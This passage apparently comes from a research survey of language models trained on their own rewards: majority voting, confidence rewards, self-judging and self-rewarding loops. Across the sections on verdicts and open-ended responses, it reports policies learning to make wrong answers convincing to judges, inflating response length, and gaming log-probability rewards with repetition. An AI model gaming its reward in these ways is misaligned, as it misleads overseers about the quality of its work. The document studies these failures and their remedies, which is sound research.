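The last result is less surprising given how weak the penalty is. With $\beta = 0.005$, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ in the exact solution is $e^{200}$, so the penalty places almost no limit on where the policy ends up. A much stronger penalty would constrain the policy if the reference model stayed fixed, but it would also limit the gains.

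Even with the most stable combination of settings, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data. The team concludes that collapse is a fundamental limit of such rewards, not an engineering problem. One small model and four settings are limited evidence for such a strong conclusion, but it is plausible because every attempt to prevent the collapse by tuning failed.

### How five rewards fail

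The same team compared five self-rewards on the same model and data, with separately tuned settings for each.

| Reward | What raises it | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement on the final answer | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token distributions far from uniform | Slow decline, with smaller gains |
| Probability of the response | A high product of token probabilities | Very short responses |
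| Average log-probability per token | Likely tokens | Repetition |
| Negative token entropy | Little uncertainty about each next token | Repetition |

As in Huang and colleagues' selection test, the responses are short because each extra token can only lower the product of the token probabilities. Averaging the log-probability per token removes that incentive, but it lets the model increase its reward by repeating itself after it has finished answering. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and the model adds 400 tokens of repetition that average −0.01 because they are so predictable. The average for the whole response rises to about −0.11, although its total log-probability falls from −50 to −54.

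Majority voting avoids both problems because it uses only the final answer. Self-certainty was the least sensitive to the settings and stayed stable with any number of responses per problem, but it didn't improve the model much under those conditions.

### Training on one problem at a time

To see how the reward affects individual answers, the team trained Qwen3-1.7B separately on each of 25 MATH problems, 100 times over. The reward was the average log-probability per token rather than a vote. On 22 of the 25 problems, training made the model more confident but didn't change whether greedy decoding gave the right answer.

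Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the two that improved, the highest-scoring response among the eight samples was usually correct even while greedy decoding was wrong. This fits the theory of a single round, in which sharpening can lead the model to a likely response that greedy decoding misses. In the one that got worse, the highest-scoring response alternated between right and wrong.

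The team also trained on six problems for which the highest-scoring response was mostly wrong. The model's answers to two other problems still went from wrong to right. These were the same two that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so it was already close to answering them correctly. The result shows that training on one problem can improve the answer to another, but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

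### Small sets of problems and wrong majorities

The number of training problems mattered more than most other settings. The team drew sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO and trained on each set for 600 steps of 32 problems. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more; the results at 32 and 512 each held in all three runs. Every run had the same number of steps, so longer training doesn't explain the collapses. The model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest.

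The team attributes this result to the model's ability to memorise answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps, its KL divergence from the base model was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Ding's theory of a shared direction, which gives a critical number of problems, also fits the result. Under either explanation, the result helps explain why TTRL works as well as it does, since competition papers contain few problems. When the team trained on the 40 questions of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and stayed up, both on those questions and on AIME 2024.

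Another experiment tested whether small training sets are safe even when the votes are wrong. It used 32 problems on which the base model's most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. One or two of the labels were right in a few early training steps, and none were right after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still went up.

### The problem of random rewards

If a model improves when almost all of its labels are wrong, improvement under majority voting is poor evidence that the votes were correct. Ding also mentions a 2025 finding by Shao and colleagues that even random rewards can help some base models.

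A random reward favours no response over any other on average, so the benefit must come from something else in the procedure. Small changes in how a model writes can improve its accuracy considerably. Zhang and colleagues forced Qwen3-4B to begin every response with "Alright", as its trained counterpart often does, and changed nothing else. Accuracy on 120 AIME questions rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning with true answers.

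This also weakens the finding that self-rewards work as well as true answers early in training. If the first few hundred steps mostly teach a model to finish its responses and put the answer in the right place, many different rewards will seem to work as well as true answers at first. Later in training, the model keeps improving with true answers but not with votes.

Zuo and colleagues responded to Shao and colleagues' work by testing more model families. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 43.9% to 61.6% on MATH-500, Mistral-Nemo from 40.8% to 51.0% and DeepSeek-Math-7B from 42.3% to 52.4%. On AIME, Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero. These results make it less likely that TTRL depends on a peculiarity of Qwen models, but they don't separate the effect of the votes from the effect of the rest of the training.

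To show that a model's judgement is worth training on, an experiment needs a control with random rewards. This control would use the same base model, problems and number of updates, but shuffle the majority-vote rewards among the responses to each problem. The same number of responses would then earn a reward, regardless of whether they agreed with the majority. A second control could reward any response that finishes with a readable answer. Only the gain beyond both controls would be evidence that the model's judgement is useful for training. These studies rely on comparisons with the base model and with true answers, which cannot provide that evidence.

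### Remedies

Some of the fixes researchers have tried require labels. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems with true answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. This worked well because accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step. The method needs few labels, but it can only be used where someone knows the answers.

They also took the votes once, from the base model, and trained on those fixed labels. This was about as accurate as taking new votes during training and much more stable, so updating the judge helped little in their experiment. However, accuracy still fell to zero with fixed labels in the 2026 study's run with a single vote on each of 1,024 problems.

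Their third remedy was to train only on the one-third of DAPO questions with the largest majorities, which can be selected without labels. The model kept improving over three passes and reached about the same level as a model trained on the full set with true answers. Large majorities tend to be right, so this filter removes many wrong labels, but it keeps the wrong labels the model is most confident in.

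Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, explain why no method of this kind can catch every wrong vote. A vote can be wrong because the sample was small or because the model's most probable answer is wrong. Drawing more samples reveals the first kind of error, but in general only outside supervision can reveal the second. Their method updates the model less where the vote looks unreliable, and it matched or beat the best existing variant of TTRL in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test.

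*Co-rewarding* (2025) reduces collapse by taking the reward from a second view of the data and from a source other than the current policy. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with external tools, so the reward is no longer a self-reward and a popular wrong answer can lose the vote.

### Collapse as a measurement

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* proposes predicting a base model's gain from reinforcement learning with true answers by how long it takes to collapse when trained on majority votes. The team argues that the later a model collapses, the better its confidence tracks correctness and the more it should gain. They define the collapse step as the point at which fewer than 1% of the rewards agree with the true ones. Across seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, a later collapse step was associated with a larger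 gain on AIME 2024 from training on true answers. The collapse step predicted this gain better than the usual measure, how many problems a model can solve in 256 attempts.

With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the test used about 1.2 billion tokens for all seven models, compared with 6.7 billion for the full training it predicts. Three of the models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so the correlation may be due in large part to the gap between these two groups.

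The collapse step is defined as the point where agreement with the true rewards falls below 1%, so finding it requires true answers, although the team says it doesn't. A developer without labels could perhaps watch for a sudden rise in the majority-vote reward instead.

### Small models and single answers

The largest model in these training runs has 32 billion parameters, and most have 8 billion or fewer. It is unclear whether larger models would do better. Zuo and colleagues found that bigger models were generally more accurate after TTRL, but they trained on small test sets, where collapse is rare. When trained on the full DAPO dataset, Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8B model based on Llama collapsed about 40 steps before the 3B version. Earlier training also mattered. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, while a version already tuned on worked examples improved at first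 and collapsed later.

Nearly all of the training was on mathematics. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compares four confidence rewards with true rewards on programming problems, but a program can check the answers to these too. Researchers noticed that accuracy was falling while the self-reward rose because they could check the answers, and the same training run would look successful on a task where they couldn't.

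Few experiments cover open-ended tasks, but Zhao and colleagues tested their 3B models on AlpacaEval, in which another language model compares responses to general instructions with those of a reference model. Training on mathematics problems with self-certainty as the reward raised the win rate from 3.7% to 7.1%. Rewarding correct answers to the same problems raised it to 6.9%, so most of the gain probably came from practice at writing orderly responses rather than from self-certainty being a good measure of their quality.

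## Experiments in which the model judges whether its own answers are correct

Confidence and agreement are indirect signs that an answer is right. A developer can also ask the model whether an answer is correct and use its verdict as the reward. This works for proofs and programs, which are hard to compare by voting, and the model may notice a mistake that its confidence doesn't reflect. Most experiments still use problems with known answers, so that researchers can check how often the verdicts are right.

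### How much a verdict can add

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure the value of a model's verdicts by what they call the generation-verification gap. In its simplest form, this is the accuracy of the answers the model accepts minus the accuracy of all its answers. Suppose a share $a$ of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a share $t$ of the right ones and a share $f$ of the wrong ones, its false-positive rate. It then accepts a share $p = at + (1-a)f$ of all answers, and discarding the rest changes accuracy by

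$$\frac{at}{p} - a = \frac{a(1-a)(t-f)}{p}.$$

The verdicts help only if the judge accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones. If half the answers are right and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, accuracy among the accepted answers is 90%, up from 50% among all answers. If it still accepts 90% of the right ones but also 80% of the wrong ones, accuracy rises only to 53%.

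Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from base models of the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. On mathematics problems, nearly all judging methods failed to improve small models such as Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2 7B, although these models could solve some of the problems. Larger models improved, most reliably when they reasoned before giving a score. With that method, the share of the possible improvement that models achieved grew steadily with pre-training computation.

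The team also had models judge each other. The gain rose with the judge's ability and fell with the answering model's ability, presumably because a stronger model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. Most models gained nothing on questions about facts, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. When a model repeatedly judged its own answers and trained on those it accepted, the gain shrank to about zero within a few rounds.

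Outside those repeated rounds, the answers came from models that had not been trained on the judge's verdicts. Training on the verdicts can change $f$ as well as $a$, because a wrong answer that the judge accepts gets the same reward as a right one.

### A hidden check on the verdicts

Zhou (2026) measured this effect with Qwen3 models in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. In each of two rounds, the model answered 128 school arithmetic questions from GSM8K, four times per question, and judged its own answers. Zhou then trained it with DPO on pairs of answers to the same question, one accepted and one rejected. A program compared the final answers with the true ones, but neither the judging nor the training used the results.

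On the 1,319 test questions, the share of answers that the 4-billion-parameter model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs. The share that was correct went from 21% to 20%. Three more rounds, tested on a smaller set of questions, kept acceptance near 90% and didn't clearly change accuracy.

The model solves about 93% of these questions when it can reason freely. Zhou deliberately lowered its accuracy to 21% by switching off its thinking mode and having it return only a short structured answer with a brief trace of its working. This produces many wrong answers that the judge could mistakenly accept. It also makes the experiment unlike ordinary training, in which developers let models reason at length.

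The judge was poor even before training, when it accepted 96% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones. By the formula above, discarding the rejected answers would have raised accuracy from 21% to 28%. After training, in the run with the smallest effect, the judge accepted 91% of the wrong answers. Discarding the rejected answers would then have raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, so training had removed most of the little information in the verdicts.

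To test whether the judge's reward caused this, Zhou repeated the training with a reward for matching the true answer. Acceptance then stayed level relative to accuracy, and accuracy rose by three percentage points. The control shows that DPO alone doesn't make wrong answers more convincing. But even this perfect reward raised accuracy only slightly, so the flat accuracy in the main experiment is weak evidence against self-judgement. The rise in the false-positive rate is stronger evidence.

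The result partly carried over to Google's Gemma-3-12B. In three of five runs, the judge's acceptance rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points with no clear change in accuracy, and in the other two it didn't rise. With this little training, whether the model learns to give answers that the judge wrongly accepts seems to depend on chance.

### The gap between verdicts and truth

The difference between the share of answers the judge accepts and the share that is right follows directly from its error rates. The judge accepts the right answers it doesn't wrongly reject, plus the wrong answers it lets through. If $n = 1 - t$ is the false-negative rate, the share of right answers it rejects, then

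$$p - a = a(1-n) + (1-a)f - a = (1-a)\,f - a\,n.$$

In Zhou's main experiment, $a = 0.209$, $f = 0.651$ and $n = 0.036$ before training, so the gap was already $0.515 - 0.008 = 0.507$, about two thirds of its final value of 0.735.

Since $f$ is at most 1, the gap is at most $1-a$, the share of wrong answers. So a model that is right 90% of the time can overstate its accuracy by at most ten percentage points.

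| Model and task | Starting accuracy | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, arithmetic, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| Qwen3-4B, common misconceptions | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | not reported |

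With reasoning, the gap was much smaller, mainly because there were few wrong answers to accept. The judge still accepted more than half of them. A useless judge can also produce a small gap. If half the answers are right and the judge accepts half of the answers at random, the gap is zero.

Zhou calls the ceiling a falsifiable prediction, but it is one only when $a$ is the accuracy before training, as in the table. The prediction then assumes that training doesn't make the model worse. If $a$ is the current accuracy, the ceiling holds by definition, because no judge can accept more than 100% of answers.

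Hard problems can produce a high error rate even when reasoning isn't restricted. In another experiment, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, with a generous limit on the length of its reasoning. Zhou selected programs that the model judged correct, without training it. Increasing the number of candidates from one to 16 widened the gap between the model's verdicts and the results of hidden tests from 0.20 to 0.59. The share of selected programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

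### Other judges and panels of judges

Zhou had other models judge Qwen3-4B's answers from before and after training. If the policy had merely learned a quirk of its own judge, a different model should not rate the later answers higher.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
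| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 44% | 55% |

Every judge accepted more of the wrong answers after training, though Llama's rate rose much less than the others'. Requiring all three model families to agree helped only a little, because they tended to accept the same wrong answers. After training, all three accepted the same 55% of wrong answers, compared with the 47% expected if their errors had been independent.

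Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. Every judge accepts an answer that is plausible enough, so the answer passes any voting rule in which an extra "yes" never counts against it. The argument fails if one judge can detect errors unrelated to plausibility, for example by running a program.

Training directly on the panel's unanimous verdict was worse than using the panel to check finished answers. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Qwen3-14B, which had no part in the reward, went from accepting 56% of them to 85%. Song and colleagues found that combining several ways of judging can improve selection, but they tested this on answers from models that hadn't been trained to satisfy the panel.

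### Frozen judges and a model of the same size

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) reports a larger comparison in which the policies wrote out their working and the judges stayed frozen. The policies were two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, first tuned on 2,000 worked GSM8K solutions. Wang trained them using GRPO with no KL penalty against eight judges, in 12 combinations of policy and judge. Each judge read the problem and the solution and had to answer "Yes" or "No" without reasoning first. The reward depended on how much more probable "Yes" was than "No".

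| Policy | Source of reward | Answers the judge accepts | Greedy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2-1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 1.5B | True answers | – | 61% → 65% |

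The first row comes closest to self-judgement. The policy and the judge are the same size and from the same family, and the judge solves 60.5% of the problems, about as many as the policy does at the start. They differ in that the judge had general instruction tuning and the policy did not. After about 21 steps of 64 answers each, the judge's false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) had risen halfway from its starting value to 100%. By the end it was 98%.

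Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points in this pair, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy grew from 0.17 to 0.56. If accuracy had stayed at its starting level, the gap could not have exceeded 0.39. Zhou's assumption that training leaves accuracy unchanged therefore doesn't hold in general, and the gap can exceed the policy's initial error rate.

No combination raised average greedy accuracy by more than four percentage points at any stage. With true answers as the reward, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points on a larger test set (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so its lack of improvement with the judges is due to the judges. The 0.5B policy made no detectable gain even with true answers, so its lack of improvement can't be attributed to the judges.

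Some of the failing runs looked successful during training. In the same-size pair, the accuracy of the sampled training answers rose from 49% to 66% within 50 steps. Wang examined four other combinations with such a rise and found that it came mostly from sharpening, in which the samples concentrate on the answers that greedy decoding already gave. With the 3B judge, for example, the 1.5B policy's sampled accuracy rose by 23 points by step 50, while its greedy accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which could be chance.

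The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly ordinary failed solutions. One that the 7B judge accepted correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Wang classified 220 of these answers: 127 had a wrong plan, such as a missing step, and 54 had an arithmetic slip. They contained no strange strings or appeals to the judge, so a filter for suspicious text would not have caught them.

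Better judges were harder to fool, but the study does not establish whether this depends only on the judge's own ability or on its lead in ability over the policy. In two comparisons that Wang had planned in advance, the judge with the greater lead was fooled sooner, which counts against the second explanation. However, twelve overlapping combinations of judge and policy are too few to separate the two explanations statistically, and the only judge smaller than its policy came from another model family and solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

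This distinction matters for self-judgement because the judge is never more capable than the model it judges. If only the judge's ability matters, and not its lead over that model, larger models should become safer judges of themselves. Wang's largest policy had 1.5 billion parameters, which is too small to test this. An attempt to predict how badly a judge would fail, using measurements taken before training, was also inconclusive, with only three judges held back for the test.

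### Making the judge answer first

Zhou told the judge to solve each problem independently. A stronger prompt told it to recompute the answer and reject the one shown if uncertain, but it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers after training. Zhou then required the judge to write "My answer:" followed by its own result before comparing it with the answer shown, which passed only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2% on the 128-question test set, and the judge's own answer was right 97% of the time.

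Under this rule, the judge accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its error rate on the questions the policy got wrong. Hiding the policy's answer until the judge has finished its own gives the same protection. On the full test set, the judge with the answer hidden accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of right ones, both before and after the policy was trained to fool the ordinary judge.

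Zhou concludes that the ordinary judge is able to check answers but fails because seeing the answer biases its verdict. That is probably part of the explanation, but the new procedure changes more than the order. The ordinary judge could write at most 256 tokens and had to return a score followed by an explanation. In the later Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems without seeing the answer had 2,048 tokens and could reason freely. The verdict also depended on an exact match instead of the model's opinion. A fairer test would give both judges the same token limit and the same freedom to reason.

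Using the hidden-answer version as the reward prevented the inflation. It accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but accuracy stayed flat. It is also close to a reward for agreement, because it rewards the policy for matching another answer that the same model produced under better conditions. If the model makes the same mistake in both roles, the reward reinforces it, as a wrong majority vote does. Zhou acknowledges that the protection depends on the two roles making largely independent errors.

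The procedure also needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that can be matched automatically. An essay has no single answer to match, and two correct programs may look quite different. For the coding problems, Zhou had the judge commit to its own solution before scoring the candidate. This reduced the 8B judge's gap from 0.38 to 0.23 with 16 candidates, but increased the 1.7B judge's gap from 0.59 to 0.64 because most of that model's own solutions were wrong.

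### Puzzles that are easy to check

In Countdown, the player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. For example, 2, 3, 5 and 7 can make 24 as 3 × 7 + 5 − 2. Finding an expression may take many attempts, but checking one takes a few seconds of arithmetic.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B base models on 4,000 such puzzles, with the model's own verdict as the reward. True accuracy kept rising, and both models did better than when the reward was the average log-probability per token. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200, apparently because the policy found answers that the judge wrongly accepted, but their accuracy then recovered. An instruction-tuned version of the 1.7B model started above 60% accuracy and passed 80%.

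The main text mentions a ground-truth scoring function in the same sentence as self-verification, which makes it slightly unclear which one supplied the reward. However, the study reports the self-verification reward separately from the true one and tracks how often they agree. Most likely, the policy was trained on the model's own verdicts, and the scoring function was used to measure actual correctness and to supply the reward for a comparison run.

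The judge's two prompts, given in the appendix, contain only the extracted expression, the available numbers and the target, without the policy's reasoning. Both break the task into steps, such as checking that the expression uses each number exactly once and equals the target. The second prompt also tells the judge to reject anything that isn't a valid expression and not to look for a solution itself. The base model improved only with the second prompt, while the instruction-tuned model improved with both.

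Simonds, Lopez and colleagues had found the same sensitivity a year earlier in *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B, using a frozen copy of the model to judge only the text inside its answer tags. With three of the four judge prompts they tried, the model learned to produce wrong Countdown answers that the judge accepted. With the fourth, the most explicit, it gained about 20%, roughly as much as when a program judged the answers. The team had revised the prompts to reduce false positives, which it measured with the program. Without true answers, they would have had trouble telling which prompt worked.

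They then tried integration, where differentiating a result to check it is usually easier than finding it. The judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones, and the policy still improved. The formula for filtering shows why this is plausible. The team puts the starting accuracy at 54% after allowing for badly formatted answers, so with these error rates about 91% of accepted answers would be right. Zhou's judge would have raised accuracy only from 21% to 28%.

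In a further experiment, the model also wrote its own practice problems. Its score on the 20-question qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition, rose to 43% and then levelled off. Simonds and colleagues describe the rise as an 8% improvement, which is fewer than two questions. They suspect that the frozen judge was preventing further gains.

These successes suggest that a high error rate alone doesn't make self-judgement fail. The 1.7B base model finished its Countdown training below 60% accuracy, so it was producing many wrong answers throughout. A high error rate gives the policy more chances to produce a wrong answer that the judge accepts, but whether it does depends on the judge.

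The difference in how easy the answers are to check seems more important. Huang and colleagues' premise that checking an answer is easier than producing one clearly holds for Countdown, because the expression contains everything the judge needs. But to check an answer such as "31 pictures" to a school arithmetic question, the judge has to solve the problem again or follow every step of the working, and a fluent solution with one wrong step can mislead it.

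The Countdown judges also never saw the policy's working, so the policy couldn't persuade them with a plausible argument. This could explain part of their success, but the experiments don't separate it from the fact that Countdown answers are easy to check. Researchers could test this by showing a Countdown judge the full reasoning, or a GSM8K judge only the final number, and leaving the rest of the training unchanged.

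### When training changes the judge

The judges in Wang's and Simonds and colleagues' experiments couldn't change. If the policy and the judge share their weights throughout training, the expected reward can rise in two ways:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\, r_\theta(x,y)\big].$$

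The first term makes high-scoring answers more likely, and the second raises the judge's scores for answers the policy already gives. Algorithms such as GRPO normally compute only the first. But an update to the shared weights can still change the judge's verdicts, and the reward does not penalise a drift towards "yes".

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, tested self-judging at the AI company Cohere with instructions that a program can check, such as using a certain keyword or staying under a length limit. They split each instruction into a checklist, and the judge assessed each item separately. When Cohere's Command R7B judged itself with shared weights, its score on IFEval, a test of such instructions, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. The team attributes the drop to the judge eventually approving almost everything.

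With a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, the score after 200 steps was 73.8%, so training neither helped nor hurt. A separate 20-billion-parameter judge using the same checklists raised the score to 82.4%. Freezing the judge apparently prevented the decline, but this model's verdicts weren't good enough to learn from. A language model may miscount words or overlook a forbidden one, though a program can check both easily.

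The team made the shared version work by also training it as a judge. The training data combined examples with known labels and the model's recent answers, which the model labelled itself when repeated verdicts mostly agreed. A penalty discouraged "yes" verdicts on answers that had failed some part of the checklist. After 100 steps the score reached 77.0%, a modest gain. Because the training used labelled examples, this result isn't evidence that the model could have stabilised itself.

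Training a model only to solve problems is unlikely to make it a better judge of its answers, so a self-judge may not keep pace with the policy. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that models that became better at solving problems didn't become better at checking their own solutions to the same task. However, training a model only to check its solutions also improved its ability to solve the problems, which suggests that labels for checking can improve both skills.

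### Proofs with a trained judge

Mathematical proofs are a harder test because they have no final answer to match and can take an expert a long time to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at DeepSeek found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct even when a separate judge easily found flaws, so they trained the judge first.

Mathematicians scored a set of model-written proofs as 0 for fatally flawed, 0.5 for minor errors and 1 for complete. A judge model then received more reward the closer its scores were to theirs. It could still give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws it reported, so the researchers trained a second model, using further expert scores, to check whether those flaws existed. The average quality of the judge's analyses, as measured by this second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

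The policy then wrote a proof followed by an assessment of it. The proof's score from the trained judge counted for 76% of the reward, and the quality of the self-assessment for 24%. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the policy rates it as worthless and correctly explains why, and nothing if the policy rates it as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The reward therefore encourages the policy to look for its own mistakes, which a reward based on the policy's own approval would not do.

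As the policy improved, its errors became harder to find, and the judge needed new training examples. The team had the judge analyse each new proof many times and kept the lowest score if enough checks confirmed the flaws behind it. If repeated attempts found no real flaw, the proof received a 1. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels entirely replaced the human ones, and the team reports that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement.

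The final model wrote and checked its own proofs in a long search, with 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 checks of each. Expert graders judged that it solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. On problems it couldn't fully solve, it usually identified the real flaws in its proofs.

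Self-judgement can thus work on tasks whose answers are hard to check, at least after the judge has learned from experts. Shao and colleagues didn't run the same procedure with an untrained judge, but their policy initially tended to approve its own flawed proofs, which suggests that the procedure would have worked poorly.

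## Experiments on open-ended responses that the model scores itself

A letter of complaint has no correct answer for a program to check, so researchers can't expose a self-judge's mistakes by secretly comparing final answers, as Zhou could in arithmetic. A self-judge can still score the letter, and this use of self-reward is the closest to what RLHF was designed for. To tell whether training helped, most researchers ask a stronger language model which response is better.

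### One round of self-rewarding

Most later work follows the procedure that Yuan and colleagues at Meta published in January 2024. They first tuned Llama 2 70B on human-written examples of following instructions and on examples of scoring responses. Each round then had five steps:

1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat, wrote new prompts after seeing eight examples.
2. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt.
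3. The same policy scored each response three times using the five-point prompt, and the team averaged the scores.
4. The responses with the highest and lowest averages became a DPO pair, unless all four had tied.
5. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ produced the next model, which wrote and scored the responses in the following round.

If the four averages are 4.33, 4, 3.67 and 3, the policy trains on only the first and last responses. The first round produced 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

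| Model | AlpacaEval win rate | Average length in characters | Agreement with human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on the human examples | 9.9% | 1,092 | 78.7% |
| After one round | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

The win rate is the share of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 preferred the model's response to GPT-4 Turbo's. Yuan and colleagues call the human-tuned model their first iteration, so their three iterations include two rounds of self-reward.

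The last column shows how often the judge put two human-written responses in the same order as people did. The scoring examples produced most of the improvement, raising agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two rounds added another three points without new scoring examples, which is encouraging, but the test covered only 541 responses, so part of that gain may be chance. The test also used responses by different people, whereas in training the judge has to distinguish between four responses by the same model.

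When the team left out the scoring examples, the judge gave nearly everything a 4, and the two rounds produced only 541 and 429 usable pairs. The model still improved, but much less. The wording of the prompt mattered even more. A multiple-choice version of the five-point scale reduced agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 26.6%, a drop the team could detect only because it had those rankings.

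For each of 50 instructions, three of the researchers also compared a response from each model with one from a baseline tuned only on the instruction examples, without knowing which was which. The later models had a larger advantage over the baseline, so GPT-4's preferences probably don't explain the whole gain. However, a response's length could have revealed which model wrote it.

### Longer responses or better ones

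Responses more than doubled in length over the two rounds, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the win rate. AlpacaEval later added a length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the result would be if length made no difference. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports both win rates for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a smaller open model, trained with much the same procedure.

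| Rounds | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 |

The first round seems to have improved the responses a little. The next two made them longer, and the length-controlled win rate fell almost to its starting value. Anyone looking only at the ordinary win rate would have concluded that all three rounds helped.

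This model's judge was only about 60% accurate on a benchmark of labelled comparisons, so the result doesn't prove that length explains the 70B model's gains. But the result does make the missing length-controlled figures for the 70B model more important.

### Training the judge as well

In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding rounds, the model is rewarded for good responses but not for good scoring, so its judging improves only if practice at responding happens to improve it too. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) added a third role for the same model, the meta-judge, which compares two of the model's judgements of the same response and decides which follows the scoring rubric more accurately.

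The model, initially Llama-3-8B-Instruct, wrote seven responses to each prompt and judged each response 11 times. The meta-judge then compared pairs of judgements, in both orders, for the response whose scores varied most. The wins and losses gave each judgement an Elo rating, and the highest- and lowest-rated judgements became a DPO pair. The model trained on these pairs together with the usual pairs of responses.

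They also changed how the preference pairs are selected, to keep responses from getting longer. All responses with scores between $(1-\rho)S_{\max} + \rho S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$ count as equally good, and the shortest of them becomes the preferred response. If the highest score is 5, the lowest is 3 and $\rho = 0.2$, the preferred response is the shortest one that scores at least 4.6. The rejected response is the longest of those with scores near the lowest.

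Over four rounds, the length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5% to 39.4%, while average length increased only from 1,943 to 2,003 characters. The same procedure without the meta-judge reached 35.5%, so most of the improvement came from ordinary self-rewarding with length control, and the meta-judge added about four points. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of more difficult prompts, the procedure scored 29.1% with the meta-judge and 27.3% without it, with overlapping confidence intervals.

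The meta-judge seems to have made the judge improve sooner, but it made little difference by the fourth round. After two rounds, the judge agreed with GPT-4 on 72% of the pairs it didn't score as ties, compared with 60% without the meta-judge. After four rounds, agreement was 79% with the meta-judge and 78% without it.

The meta-judge also became biased quickly. It preferred the judgement with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. Training on its choices raised the average score the judge gave from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good responses from better ones. Wu and colleagues trained the judge only in the first two rounds and report that the meta-judge's bias towards one position prevented further improvement in the third. The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira,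 2026) lists such shared biases among the main unsolved problems of using models to judge judgements.

### Learning less from doubtful pairs

Choosing the best and worst of several responses nearly always produces a label, even if a person would find the responses equally good. One way to limit the damage from such labels is to train less on the ones that judges disagree about.

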